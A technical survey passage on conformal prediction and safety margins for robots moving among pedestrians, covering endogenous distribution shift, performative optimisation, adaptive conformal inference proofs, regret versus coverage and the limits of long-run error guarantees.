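The crowd's behavior can also change because engineers installed the margin. The margin determines how the robot moves, which affects how people walk, and that determines the prediction errors from which the engineers calculated the margin. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this endogenous distribution shift. In its setting, engineers first collect data with a controller that has no margin. They then use the data to calibrate a margin and install it, so people respond to a controller that was not in use when the data were collected.

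Suppose people walk more freely around a robot that leaves them room, so that each extra metre of margin adds 0.4 metres to every prediction error. With no margin, 95% of errors are below 0.6 metres, so a robot using a margin of r metres needs a margin of 0.6 + 0.4r to cover 95% of errors. Engineers who record data at r = 0.5 find that they need 0.8 metres. Once they use 0.8, the required margin rises to 0.92, and once they use 0.92, it rises to 0.97. Each new margin is still too small, but the shortfall shrinks as r approaches 1 metre, where the required and actual margins are equal. If each metre of margin added 1.2 metres of error instead, the required margin would always exceed the actual one, however many times the engineers recalibrated.

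A calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the state is a number x that starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the engineers' model, a command u moves x at velocity u, but x actually moves at velocity −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. During calibration, the controller always commands −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The largest model error stays below 1.34 in 90% of runs.

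The engineers now add a safety filter based on a barrier function, with a margin of 1.34 for model error. The filter requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x. According to the model, this pushes x away from the boundary, but in reality it pushes x towards it, and every run becomes unsafe. Every run also has a model error above 1.34, so the old and new errors have no values in common and the total variation distance between them is 1. A larger margin would not help, because for any margin above 1 the filter sends commands that cause errors larger than the margin.

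### Looking for a margin that fits its own crowd

The basic certificate in *Performative Scenario Optimization* covers only the crowd that the old decision produced. The paper also looks for a performative solution, which it defines as a decision that is optimal under the distribution it produces. In the simple model, that decision is r = 1 metre. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that a performative solution exists if, among other conditions, the distribution changes continuously with the decision and every distribution leaves at least one acceptable design. The last condition excludes the runaway case, in which large margins produce crowds that no available margin can handle.

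To find the solution, engineers deploy a decision, collect fresh scenarios under it, solve the scenario program again and repeat. The paper proves that this converges with probability one if each round shrinks the distance between any two starting decisions by at least some fixed factor, and if the number of scenarios per round grows like the logarithm of the round number. The proof also requires that the objective is strongly convex and that, for any candidate design, a change in the deployed decision changes the probability of meeting the constraint by at most a constant L times the size of that change.

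This last assumption has a useful consequence for the rounds before convergence. It plays the same role as the total variation bound, so a new margin's violation probability in its own crowd is at most

ε + L · | r_new − r_old |,

with confidence 1 − β. Small updates therefore weaken the certificate only a little. But the engineers must know L, and the method does not estimate it.

The paper's demonstration simulates a filter that blocks attempts to trick a language model into harmful answers, while attackers reword their prompts in response. The filter and the prompts settle into a stable pattern. However, the formula for the attackers' response makes each reworded prompt easier for the filter to classify correctly, so we can learn little from the example about attackers who become harder to detect.

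### Carrying a certificate across an update

Engineers who cannot wait for convergence need a certificate for every version of the controller they deploy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) provides one for a car among pedestrians, using adversarially robust conformal prediction, a method designed for data that an adversary may alter by a limited amount. Here the limited alteration is the update's effect on the pedestrian.

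Imagine the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, meeting the old version of the car and then the new one. Let S be the prediction error in the old encounter and S̃ the error in the new one, and suppose that the update can increase the error by at most M. Then

S ≤ q implies S̃ ≤ S + M ≤ q + M.

If q is a certified margin for the old version, q + M is a certified margin for the new one, with the same ε and β. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses this argument to update the margins of teams of robots. The old and new distributions do not have to be close in total variation. If every error used to lie between 50 and 51 centimetres and now lies between 52 and 53, the total variation distance is 1, but adding 2 centimetres to the margin is enough.

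The difficulty is that M depends on the new margin, which the engineers have not chosen yet. The 2025 method assumes that the change in any error is at most κ times the change in the margin, and looks for the smallest r_new that satisfies

r_new ≥ q + κ | r_new − r_old |.

If κ is below 1, the solution is (q − κ r_old)/(1 − κ) when the margin has to grow and (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ) when it can shrink. In the simple model, where κ is 0.4, a single update from r_old = 0.5 and q = 0.8 gives exactly 1 metre, the margin that repeated recalibration only approaches. From a cautious start at 2 metres, the margin falls to 1.57, 1.33 and 1.19 metres in successive rounds and is large enough each time. But if the engineers underestimate κ as 0.2, the update from 0.5 metres gives only 0.875 metres, while the new crowd requires a margin of 0.95 metres.

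The guarantee therefore depends on knowing κ or an upper bound on it. The 2025 method also needs an initial margin that is already safe, and its proof that the margins settle requires κ below 1/3. In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, κ sometimes exceeded 1, so the authors estimated it and used it as a tuning parameter. Although the theorem did not cover those runs, the margin settled after a few rounds and the observed error rates stayed within the target.

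The 2026 work applies the same update to controllers that use barrier functions and react to the system's state during a run. The first controller need not be safe, but the system, the model and the controller must all respond in proportion to small changes, with known constants. The resulting bound on sensitivity grows exponentially with the length of a run. For example, if a small difference can double every second, a ten-second run can multiply it by about 1,000. Engineers can instead estimate the sensitivity from data, which adds a further chance of error on top of β. In a simulated maze with a 90% target, the margin covered the model error in 67% of runs when engineers calibrated once, 87% when they recalibrated without the correction, and 99.8% when they recalibrated with it. None of the three versions hit an obstacle.

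The example with the reversed command shows why κ must be below 1. When x is 0, each unit of extra margin adds two units of error. If the margin is already too small and κ is 1 or more, no value of r_new satisfies the inequality, so the engineers get no new margin, which is the correct result in this example.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the update directly. It starts from a controller assumed to be safe and tunes the ratio between the new controller's probabilities and the old one's, so engineers do not have to estimate that ratio afterwards.

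Any method that relies on κ is weakest when it has to account for pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of someone who decides whether to cross depending on how hard the car accelerates. If that person is close to undecided, a tiny change in acceleration can determine whether they stay on the kerb or end up several metres into the road, and no finite κ describes such a jump. The total variation bound is better suited to this case, because an update that changes the behaviour of only one pedestrian in a hundred adds at most one percentage point to the violation probability, however far that person moves. Engineers would still have to find out how many people change their minds, and they can't learn this from recordings made with the old margin, because nobody in them is reacting to the new one.

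## Proofs that assume nothing about the data: adaptive conformal inference and online learning

To extend a certificate to a changed crowd, engineers need a bound on the change, such as a total variation distance or the sensitivity κ. Online methods do not need this bound because they control only the total number of errors over many steps.

### Calibrated forecasts against an adversary

The idea is older than conformal prediction. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she announces. Foster and Vohra asked in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) whether she can achieve this when an adversary controls the weather. She cannot do it with a deterministic rule, because the adversary can make it rain whenever her forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, so that every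 forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that she can avoid this by drawing her forecast partly at random, provided the adversary chooses the weather without seeing the draw. Foster and Vohra proved that she can then bring the announced and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together.

A later proof uses David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem, which is about repeated games where each round yields a list of numbers instead of a single payoff. A player can steer the average list into a convex target set if, for every randomised strategy of the opponent, some reply puts the expected list in the set. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) applies this version of the theorem to forecasting. The list records the accumulated error for each figure the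 forecaster announces. If she knew the probability of rain the adversary had chosen, she would announce it. Because this reply is always available, the theorem guarantees a strategy that works without knowing the probability.

### The ACI update and its proof

ACI has an easier task, because it has to get only one frequency right, the overall error rate. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from split conformal calibration, where α determines which error on a list of recorded ones becomes the margin. ACI replaces α in that rule with a working level α_t, and corrects it after every step:

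α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size in their experiments, an error lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next prediction set. A success raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one error. α_t is a control setting, not a probability, and it can leave the range from 0 to 1. The prediction set contains every possible outcome when α_t is below 0 and is empty when α_t is above 1.

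These two conventions keep α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. When α_t is below 0, an error is impossible, so the next update raises it. When α_t is above 1, the set is empty and always wrong, so the next update lowers it. α_t can therefore get below 0 only in a single step from 0 or above, and above 1 only in a single step from 1 or below, and every step is shorter than γ.

The rest of the proof is addition. Over the first T updates, the intermediate values cancel and leave

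α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − Σ err_t),

which rearranges to

(1/T) Σ err_t − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ,

| (1/T) Σ err_t − α | ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

This argument uses no probability distribution, only arithmetic and the facts that a full prediction set always contains the outcome and an empty one never does. The bound therefore holds even if pedestrians learn the robot's update rule, see the current margin and then move so as to cause as many errors as they can. A forecaster loses to an opponent who sees the forecast first, but ACI does not have to randomise, because no outcome can make a full prediction set wrong.

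ACI also converges much faster than a calibrated forecaster. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the known error bounds for such forecasters. The classical method restricts the forecaster to a grid of m probabilities. Rounding to the grid adds an error of up to about T/m, and controlling the frequency for every probability separately adds about √(mT). Choosing m to balance the two gives a total error of order T^(2/3). In 2025 Dagan and colleagues lowered this exponent slightly and proved that no method can get it below 0.54389. For ACI, the corresponding total is the difference between the number of errors and αT, which does not grow with T.

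### The bound in numbers

With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 steps it allows an error rate of up to 28%. The rate is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 steps, or about half an hour at ten steps a second.

Only an excess of errors matters for safety, and the same proof gives a tighter bound on it. Because α_t cannot fall below −γ, the number of errors exceeds αT by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 21. The robot can make at most 121 errors in its first 1,000 steps, or 12.1%, and after 2,100 steps its error rate is at most one percentage point above the target. The figure of 181 limits how far the count can fall short of αT, which would suggest that the margins are wider than necessary.

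A cautious start reduces the excess further. With α₁ = 0 the robot never makes more than αT + 1 errors, but it begins with the widest margin its rule allows and needs 200 successes in a row to reach a level of 0.1. Gibbs and Candès argue that nobody can improve much on their bound without knowing something about the starting point. In a simplified model without noise, where one level α* is right for the new conditions, the excess approaches (α₁ − α*)/γ errors. If the robot starts at 0.1 and the right level is 0.02, this limit is 16 errors.

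With a very small target, a single error can make the prediction set include everything for a long time. Suppose α is 10⁻⁶, γ is still 0.005 and α_t is close to α when the robot makes an error. The level drops to about −0.005, and each later step raises it by only γα, or 5 × 10⁻⁹. The level takes about a million steps to return to 0, and until then the prediction set includes everything. At ten steps a second, the robot would have to treat every point in the hall as occupied for 28 hours. The guarantee still holds, because the target is one error in a million steps. If the list contains fewer than about a million recorded errors, the split conformal rule gives a full set at a level of 10⁻⁶ even before the robot makes an error.

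### What adaptation costs the robot

ACI can also adjust the margin directly, without a list of past errors. This is the threshold form:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

The same cancellation gives Σ err_t − αT = (q_{T+1} − q₁)/η. So if the margin q has increased by Δ after T steps, there have been Δ/η more errors than the allowance αT.

In the earlier crowd example, prediction errors were uniform between 0 and 1 metre and then spread to between 0 and 1.5 metres. For a target error rate of α = 0.01, the required margin grows from 0.99 to 1.485 metres. With η = 0.05, each error widens the margin by 4.95 centimetres and each success narrows it by half a millimetre. To widen the margin by the required 49.5 centimetres over T steps, the robot has to make 9.9 more errors than αT. At first it makes an error on about a third of its steps, and on average the margin grows by half the required amount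 in about 20 steps.

The robot therefore has to make errors to adapt, but it makes only about 20 in 1,000 steps, compared with about 340 for a robot with a fixed margin. A larger η reduces the number of errors needed to adapt. With η = 0.5, about one excess error is enough, but then every error, even a chance one in a calm crowd, widens the margin by half a metre. The margin then takes 99 successes to return to its previous width.

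### What the proof still requires

The robot still has to see the outcome of each prediction, and the bound covers only the steps on which it does.

The threshold form also requires a bound B that no prediction error can exceed, whatever margin the robot uses. This condition matters when the robot influences the crowd. Suppose again that each extra metre of margin adds 0.4 metres to every prediction error, and that no error would exceed 0.9 metres without a margin. Then no error exceeds a margin of 1.5 metres, and ACI reaches its target rate in the crowd that its own margins produce. The engineers do not need to know this rate of increase. But if each metre of margin adds 1.2 metres of error, ACI fails as repeated recalibration does, with the margin growing without limit and the robot erring on every step.

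Finally, the robot must be able to use a full set. Suppose the engineers cap the margin at 1.2 metres so that the robot can still get through the hall. In the crowd with errors of up to 1.5 metres, it then errs on 20% of steps forever, whatever α is. If the engineers instead keep the margin from falling below half a metre, the robot may make fewer errors than αT, but the bound on the excess still holds, because raising the margin never adds to the excess that the formula allows. Proofs of the two-sided bound also require that the robot be able to use the empty set, since a robot with a perfect predictor could not otherwise bring its error rate up to α.

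### Regret is a different quantity from coverage

ACI is a form of gradient descent, the standard method of online learning. The loss it descends is the pinball loss, which for a margin q and a prediction error S is

(1 − α)(S − q) if S > q, and α(q − S) otherwise.

With α = 0.05, a margin one centimetre too small incurs 19 times the loss of a margin one centimetre too large. As q grows, the loss falls at rate 1 − α if there was an error and rises at rate α if there was none. A gradient descent step on this loss with step size η is exactly the threshold update.

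Online learning theory usually judges a method by its regret, here the excess of its total pinball loss over that of the best fixed margin in hindsight. Low regret does not imply the right error rate. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, construct a sequence on which a method has no regret and is wrong every time. Their example uses a 50% target error rate, but it also works at 5%. If the prediction errors alternate between 0.5 and 1 metre, and the robot uses margins of 0.49 and 0.99 metres respectively, its average loss is 0.0095. The best fixed margin, 1 metre, has an average loss of 0.0125. The robot therefore has a lower loss than any fixed margin, even though every pedestrian ends up outside the circle.

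They are outside the margin by only one centimetre, which explains the result, because regret depends on how far off a margin was, while coverage depends only on whether it was too small. Neither is the obvious measure of safety. A constraint with a few centimetres to spare would hold at every step in this example, and a count of errors does not show whether one of them is enormous.

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) identifies the property that ACI has instead of low regret. A sequence is in gradient equilibrium if the average slope of the loss at its points tends to zero. For the pinball loss, this means a long-run error rate of α. The paper uses the loss |θ| to show that neither gradient equilibrium nor vanishing regret implies the other. A sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero has vanishing regret, but the slope is 1 at every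 step. A sequence that alternates between 1 and −1 has an average slope that tends to zero, but its loss is 1 at every step, while staying at 0 would give no loss.

ACI's bound rests on an identity for gradient descent with a constant step size η: the average gradient over T steps equals (θ₁ − θ_{T+1})/(ηT). The average gradient therefore tends to zero whenever θ grows more slowly than T. For example, if the predictor places pedestrians too far to the left, the robot can add an offset to each forecast and adjust the offset by a fraction of the latest remaining error. The average signed sideways error then tends to zero for any sequence of bounded prediction errors.

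Low regret implies the right error rate if encounters are i.i.d., prediction errors are spread out smoothly enough and the margin does not depend on what the robot currently sees. The margin then cannot be correlated with the outcome. Ramalingam and colleagues show that the last condition is necessary. If adults always produced errors of 0.5 metres and children errors of 1 metre, a robot that recognised them could set its margin a centimetre too small every time and still have low regret, even with i.i.d. encounters.

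A stronger notion, swap regret, does work on arbitrary sequences. It compares the method with every rule that replaces each margin with another, for example using 0.9 metres whenever the robot used 0.8. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, if the prediction errors are again spread out smoothly, low swap regret is equivalent to a long-run error rate near α on the steps with each particular margin. This rules out a robot that mixes enormous margins with margins of zero. The result still concerns only frequencies, so it guarantees little about a margin that the robot has used only a few times.

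They also extend ACI to groups, such as runners and walkers, that the robot can recognise before it predicts. The margin is the sum of one term for each group the pedestrian belongs to, and an error changes only those terms. The error rate then tends to α within every group, even when groups overlap, so the robot cannot meet its overall target while erring on every runner. The proof allows the number of errors above the target in a group to grow like √T, although Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture a much smaller excess when membership is yes or no.

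Changing the loss is another way to connect regret with coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a learner that gets only partial feedback about outcomes. The loss combines errors with the size of the prediction set. With suitable weights, any method whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T covers at least a fraction 1 − α of outcomes in the long run.

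### Choosing the step size

The long-run bound holds for every fixed γ, but the robot's behaviour depends heavily on its value. The robot reacts late if γ is too small, and its margins swing between too wide and too narrow if γ is too large. The best value depends on how fast the crowd changes, which the engineers do not know.

Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, avoid choosing a single step size γ by running several copies of ACI with different step sizes. Their experiments use eight copies, with γ doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. Their method, dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), uses a weighted average of the copies' levels. After each step, it reduces the weights of copies with a high pinball loss, then adds a small equal share to every weight. A copy with a large step size, which does badly in calm periods, can then quickly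 regain influence after a shift.

The main theorem applies to any interval of time, not just the whole run. Over an interval of n steps, DtACI's average loss exceeds that of any moving sequence of levels by at most the sum of two terms, of order √(log n/n) and √(D/n), where D is the total distance the sequence moves. Slow drift therefore adds little to the bound, but the constants are large. The theorem requires a list of step sizes whose largest value exceeds 1, and for 500 steps without drift, one term alone allows an excess loss of 0.7. By comparison, the correct level has an average loss of only 0.045 when α is 0.1 and the data do not shift. The theorem shows how performance depends on drift, but its bounds are too loose to use in a safety case.

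Getting from loss to local coverage takes two further assumptions about the distribution of the data. The outcomes must have a probability density that stays above some positive value, and the chance of an error must change smoothly with the level. DtACI also loses ACI's exact long-run rate unless its two weighting parameters decay to zero. Gibbs and Candès advise against letting them decay when the rate of change may vary, because decay makes the method react more slowly. They found that keeping the parameters constant biases the long-run rate slightly, which they consider unimportant in practice.

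In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) instead let the threshold step η_t shrink, which suits stable conditions. They prove that with a constant step the margin never settles, even with i.i.d. data and a fixed predictor. Infinitely often it becomes so small that an error is certain, and infinitely often so large that an error is impossible. If η_t shrinks like t^(−0.6), then on i.i.d. data the margin converges to the correct value, and the probability of the next error converges to α if the prediction errors have a continuous distribution. On arbitrary data the long-run bound still holds, in the form (B + η₁)/(η_T T).

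The table compares a constant step of 0.1 metres with a decaying step of t^(−0.6) metres, for B = 2 metres and α = 0.01. The last two columns show how many consecutive errors it would take to widen the robot's margin by 49.5 centimetres.

| Steps so far | Bound, constant step | Bound, decaying step | Errors to widen, constant | Errors to widen, decaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 18.9 points | 5 | about 32 |
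| 10,000 | 0.21 points | 7.5 points | 5 | about 126 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 points | 1.2 points | 5 | about 1,990 |

A robot that has run for a long time in a calm hall with decaying steps therefore adapts slowly when conditions change. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound for arbitrary step sizes, so engineers can reset the step to a large value whenever they suspect a shift. The error rate still converges to α if resets are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too fast between them. However, this approach relies on a person or a monitoring system to notice the shift.

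Reaction time also depends on the list of past errors. In the original ACI, that list contains errors that older versions of the predictor made under older conditions. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute the whole list after every step, as if the current predictor had made the earlier forecasts too. This is practical only for certain regression methods, in which removing one data point changes the predictions by a simple formula. The long-run guarantee again comes from the ACI update. The paper reverses the convention for extreme levels, giving an empty set when the level is below 0. After too many errors, a robot programmed that way would make another error at every step.

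Principato and Stoltz (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, use the older theory to control the size of prediction sets as well as the error rate. They treat ACI as a repeated game in which each round's payoff consists of the error and the length of the prediction interval. A calibrated forecaster estimates how likely each level is to produce an error in the next round, and the method picks the narrowest interval with an estimated error rate of at most α. The long-run error rate is at most α for every data sequence. The average length also approaches that of ordinary conformal prediction when the data are exchangeable, but against an unrestricted opponent they can guarantee no average length shorter than the full interval.

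### Other losses, and actions instead of sets

The cancellation does not depend on err_t being 0 or 1. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, replace it with any bounded loss ℓ_t, such as how far a pedestrian came inside the required clearance:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ(ℓ_t − α).

Here α is the target for the average loss, and a larger θ produces a larger prediction set. With this method, called rolling risk control, the average loss tends to α if a full set always has a loss below α, an empty set always has a loss above it, and finite values of θ produce both of these sets. A variant controls several losses at once.

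One of their examples is a camera system that estimates the distance of every pixel in a road scene. The loss is the fraction of pixels whose true distance falls outside the predicted interval, with a target of 20%. Over 2,000 test images, the intervals contained the true distance for 80.00% of pixels on average. The intervals averaged 18 metres in length, so the error rate can match its target even when the predictions are imprecise.

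The margin can also be a curved function of θ, so that it changes faster when it is already wide. With a margin of e^θ − 1 metres and γ = 0.05, the move from 0.99 to 1.485 metres takes 4.4 excess errors instead of 9.9. It takes fewer because each error widens the margin by about 10 centimetres or more in that range, which also makes the robot overreact more to a single bad prediction.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop the prediction set and adjust the robot's behaviour itself. A setting λ determines how boldly the robot acts, for instance how little weight its planner gives to keeping away from people. After each step,

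λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(α − ℓ_t),

where ℓ_t is the loss, between 0 and 1, that the chosen action led to. This can make the robot less cautious than a prediction set would, because a badly predicted pedestrian at the far end of the hall causes no loss and has no effect on λ.

A full prediction set is never wrong, but an action has no such automatic safe choice, so the theorem has to assume one. The assumption, which they call eventual safety, is that there is a setting λ_safe with the following property. If λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most α, whatever happens in the world. Allowing K steps instead of one makes room for braking distance. The rest of the proof is familiar. After K steps below λ_safe, λ can't be lower than it was at their start, so it never falls below λ_safe − Kη. Adding up the updates then gives, for every t ≥ K,

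average loss ≤ α + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

Suppose the robot needs two seconds to get clear of people, makes ten decisions a second, and starts at λ₁ = 1 with λ_safe = 0 and η = 0.05. The excess is at most 40/t, or 4 percentage points after 1,000 decisions. Starting at λ_safe would halve this bound.

Whether a safe setting exists depends on the loss. If ℓ_t is 1 only when the moving robot hits someone, standing still is safe. If ℓ_t is 1 whenever a person is closer than the required clearance, no setting is safe because people can walk up to a parked robot, so the theorem does not apply. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a safe setting exists requires knowledge of the application. The update rule needs no model of the crowd, but engineers who want its guarantee for actions must first show that the robot has some behaviour that keeps the average loss at or below α whatever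 the crowd does.

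## Proofs of what a long-run error rate leaves open and what it costs

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps the number of errors close to αT on every sequence, but a robot can also meet this guarantee without observing the crowd.

### Predictors that ignore the data

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to keep the error rate near α. Let B be the largest possible prediction error. The robot uses a radius of B for the first 1 − α fraction of its steps and a radius of zero for the rest. A circle of radius B always contains the pedestrian and a circle of radius zero practically never does, so the error rate after T steps is within 1/T of α.

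This robot reaches its target error rate only at the end of the run. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) give a cyclic version that spreads the full sets evenly. Like the earlier robot that alternates between enormous margins and none, it outputs the full set 19 times and the empty set once in every 20 steps when α = 0.05. Its error rate is therefore exactly 5% after every cycle.

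Judged by the long-run bound alone, the cyclic predictor is better than ACI. Its error count always stays within one of αT, whereas ACI's can be off by 21 when B = 2 metres and η = 0.1 metres. Raising η tightens ACI's bound, but Liu and colleagues point out that raising it too far turns ACI into the cyclic predictor. Suppose η is 100 metres, α is 0.05 and the margin starts at zero. The first prediction is an error, which raises the margin to 95 metres. Each success then lowers it by 5 metres, so the next 19 predictions are right whatever the pedestrians do, and the margin returns to zero. With this η, the constant C in ACI's bound falls from 21 to 1.02.

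Milder forms of this occur with real data. Liu and colleagues ran several online methods on about ten years of daily American Express share prices, with a target error rate of 5%. The intervals of DtACI, which averages several copies of ACI, contained the price on 95.6% of days. That figure includes the days, at least a tenth of the total, when the interval was infinite and would have contained any price.

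### The reply from regret

Online-learning researchers reply that a method should also have low regret, which excludes the trivial predictors. Suppose every prediction error is exactly 1 metre, with B = 2 metres and α = 0.05. A fixed margin of 1 metre has zero pinball loss. The trivial predictor's margin is 1 metre too large on 95% of steps and 1 metre too small on the other 5%. Its loss therefore averages 0.095 metres per step, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Gradient descent with a well-chosen step size has regret of order √T.

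That step size is about B/√T, and it weakens the coverage guarantee. For a run of 10,000 steps, η would be 2 centimetres, and ACI's error count could be off by 101 instead of 21.

Low regret doesn't guarantee the right error rate either, as the alternating crowd in the last section showed. Liu and colleagues control the error rate with a stricter quantity called linearised regret. It is the sum of g_t(q_t − u), where q_t is the robot's margin, u is a comparison margin and g_t is the slope of the pinball loss at q_t. The slopes add up to αT minus the number of errors. If the slopes' sum were far from zero, some choice of u would make the linearised regret large, so a suitable bound for all u also limits how far the error count can be from αT. Their method needs no step size. For α = 0.05, B = 2 metres and T = 10,000, it guarantees an error rate within about 1.3 percentage points of the target.

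A robot can also have no regret over a whole run and still use too small a margin for many steps in a row. Bhatnagar and colleagues give the example of a sequence that changes scale halfway through. Suppose prediction errors are 0.1 metres for 5,000 steps and 1 metre for the next 5,000. At α = 0.05, the best fixed margin is 1 metre, which accumulates a loss of 225 metres in the first half because it is too wide. A robot that uses 0.1 metres in the first half has no loss there. In the second half, it can use no margin for 236 steps in a row and 1 metre for the rest, and still have no regret over the whole run.

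Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore bound the regret over every interval of steps. Their method starts a new copy of gradient descent at each step, gives each copy a limited lifetime, and weights the copies by performance. Its regret on any interval of k steps is at most 15B√(k(log T + 1)). In a run of 10,000 steps, however, this bound exceeds the largest possible loss on any interval shorter than about 2,500 steps. At ten steps a second, the theorem does not rule out a bad stretch of up to four minutes.

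### Errors in a row

A long-run error rate does not determine when the errors occur. At α = 0.01, a robot that makes 10,000 decisions can make 100 errors and still meet its target exactly, even if all 100 are consecutive. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, the pedestrian would then be outside the predicted circle for ten seconds.

ACI with a constant step size limits how long such a run of errors can be, because the cancellation in its proof works for any stretch of steps. Any n consecutive steps contain at most αn + (B + η)/η errors. With α = 0.01, B = 2 metres and η = 0.1 metres, the longest possible run is 21 errors, since by then the margin has reached 2 metres. With η = 0.01 metres, the longest possible run is 203 errors.

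In the share-price test, the longest run of errors was 3 days for a gradient method whose step size the researchers had tuned afterwards on the same data, 4 for Liu and colleagues' method, 6 for DtACI and 15 for an earlier method without a step size. The earlier method had an error rate of 8%, so a run of 15 would have been practically impossible in ten years of prices if its errors had been independent. Errors cluster because they have common causes, such as a market crash or, for the robot, a rush hour.

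A robot that replans ten times a second can often correct for one bad prediction at the next step, but it may not be able to correct for two seconds of bad predictions in a row.

### When one error ends the run

So far we have assumed that the robot carries on after an error. Suppose instead that an error is a collision that destroys the robot or kills someone, so the run ends there. If this happens at step τ, the record contains one error in τ steps, and the long-run bound requires |1 − ατ| ≤ C. With α = 0.01 and C = 21, this holds for every τ up to 2,200, so even a collision on the first step is consistent with the guarantee. After a recoverable error, ACI widens the margin and later successes bring the average back towards α, but that can't happen here because there are no later steps.

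The lower half of the bound makes things worse by forcing an error. If the robot makes no errors in T steps, the bound requires αT ≤ C, so the first error must come by step 2,101, after about three and a half minutes. A robot that satisfied the two-sided guarantee would therefore be certain to crash. With α = 10⁻⁶, the first error must come within about 24 days. Engineers can remove this certainty by setting a minimum margin and giving up the lower half of the bound, but the upper half still allows the first error at any time.

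No update rule can avoid this on arbitrary sequences. By the one-step argument given earlier, a method that guaranteed no errors in the first 1,000 steps, whatever the pedestrians did, would have to include every possible outcome in each of its first 1,000 prediction sets, which is the same as worst-case design.

A certificate for whole trips limits the probability of a first error, as long as new trips come from the recorded distribution. Engineers can therefore calculate the risk over the robot's planned number of trips and choose ε accordingly.

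The argument applies only to errors with irreversible consequences. If an error only makes the robot brake hard, it makes sense to control its long-run frequency. An operator that replaces wrecked robots could also average collisions over a fleet, but ACI would control that average by widening the margins only after collisions occurred.

### The price of an exact count

Even when every error is recoverable, holding the error count on every sequence has a cost in ordinary conditions. Gui and colleagues work out the smallest possible cost. They require

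| (1/T) Σ err_t − α | ≤ κT^(−b), for every sequence and every T,

where b lies between 0 and 1 and κ is a constant of at least 1/2, unrelated to the sensitivity κ used earlier. Equivalently, the number of errors must stay within κT^(1−b) of αT. A larger b makes the condition stricter, and ACI with a constant step size satisfies it with b = 1.

Now suppose that the encounters are in fact i.i.d., although the method does not know this. The ideal robot, which Gui and colleagues call an oracle, knows the distribution and always uses the radius that a new error exceeds with probability α. They define the cost of a method as the expected number of steps on which either the method or the oracle makes an error, but not both. When both draw circles around the same predicted point, using radii fixed by past data, this equals the cumulative departure from exact coverage:

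Σ E | P(error at step t, given the past) − α |.

For prediction errors with a continuous distribution, the smallest cost that any method can guarantee is of order T^max(1/2, b). A stricter condition makes the cost grow faster only when b exceeds 1/2.

The √T arises because a method has to estimate the right radius from data. When split conformal prediction is recalculated at every step from all past errors, its coverage at step t is off by roughly 1/(2√t). These deviations add up to about √T, and no method can improve on that order, even with no condition on its error count.

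The T^b comes from enforcing the error count, and even a robot given the right radius would incur it. If it always used that radius, its errors would be like independent coin tosses, and their number would vary around αT with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T), which is about 22 errors for α = 0.05 and T = 10,000. If b = 1 and κ = 2, the condition allows a deviation of only 2, so the robot has to keep departing from the right radius.

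To prove that this forces at least order T^b disagreements with the oracle when b is above 1/2, Gui and colleagues divide the run into blocks of n steps. Over one block, the oracle's excess of errors moves by about √n, while the method's excess can move by at most 2κT^(1−b). They choose n just large enough for the oracle's average movement to be twice that limit, which makes n of order T^(2−2b). The method must then disagree with the oracle on at least order √n steps in each of the T/n blocks, so the total is at least of order T/√n, which is T^b. In the example with κ = 2, a block has about 2,100 steps and forces at least four disagreements on average, or 0.2% of steps, and this share does not shrink as the run gets longer.

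Truncated split conformal prediction achieves the optimal order. Before each prediction, it checks the error count. If one more error would push the count above its upper limit, the method outputs the full set, which cannot be wrong. If one more success would push the count below its lower limit, it outputs the empty set, which is always wrong. Otherwise, it uses the ordinary split conformal radius. Every outcome still updates the calibration, including those on steps where the limits forced a full or empty set.

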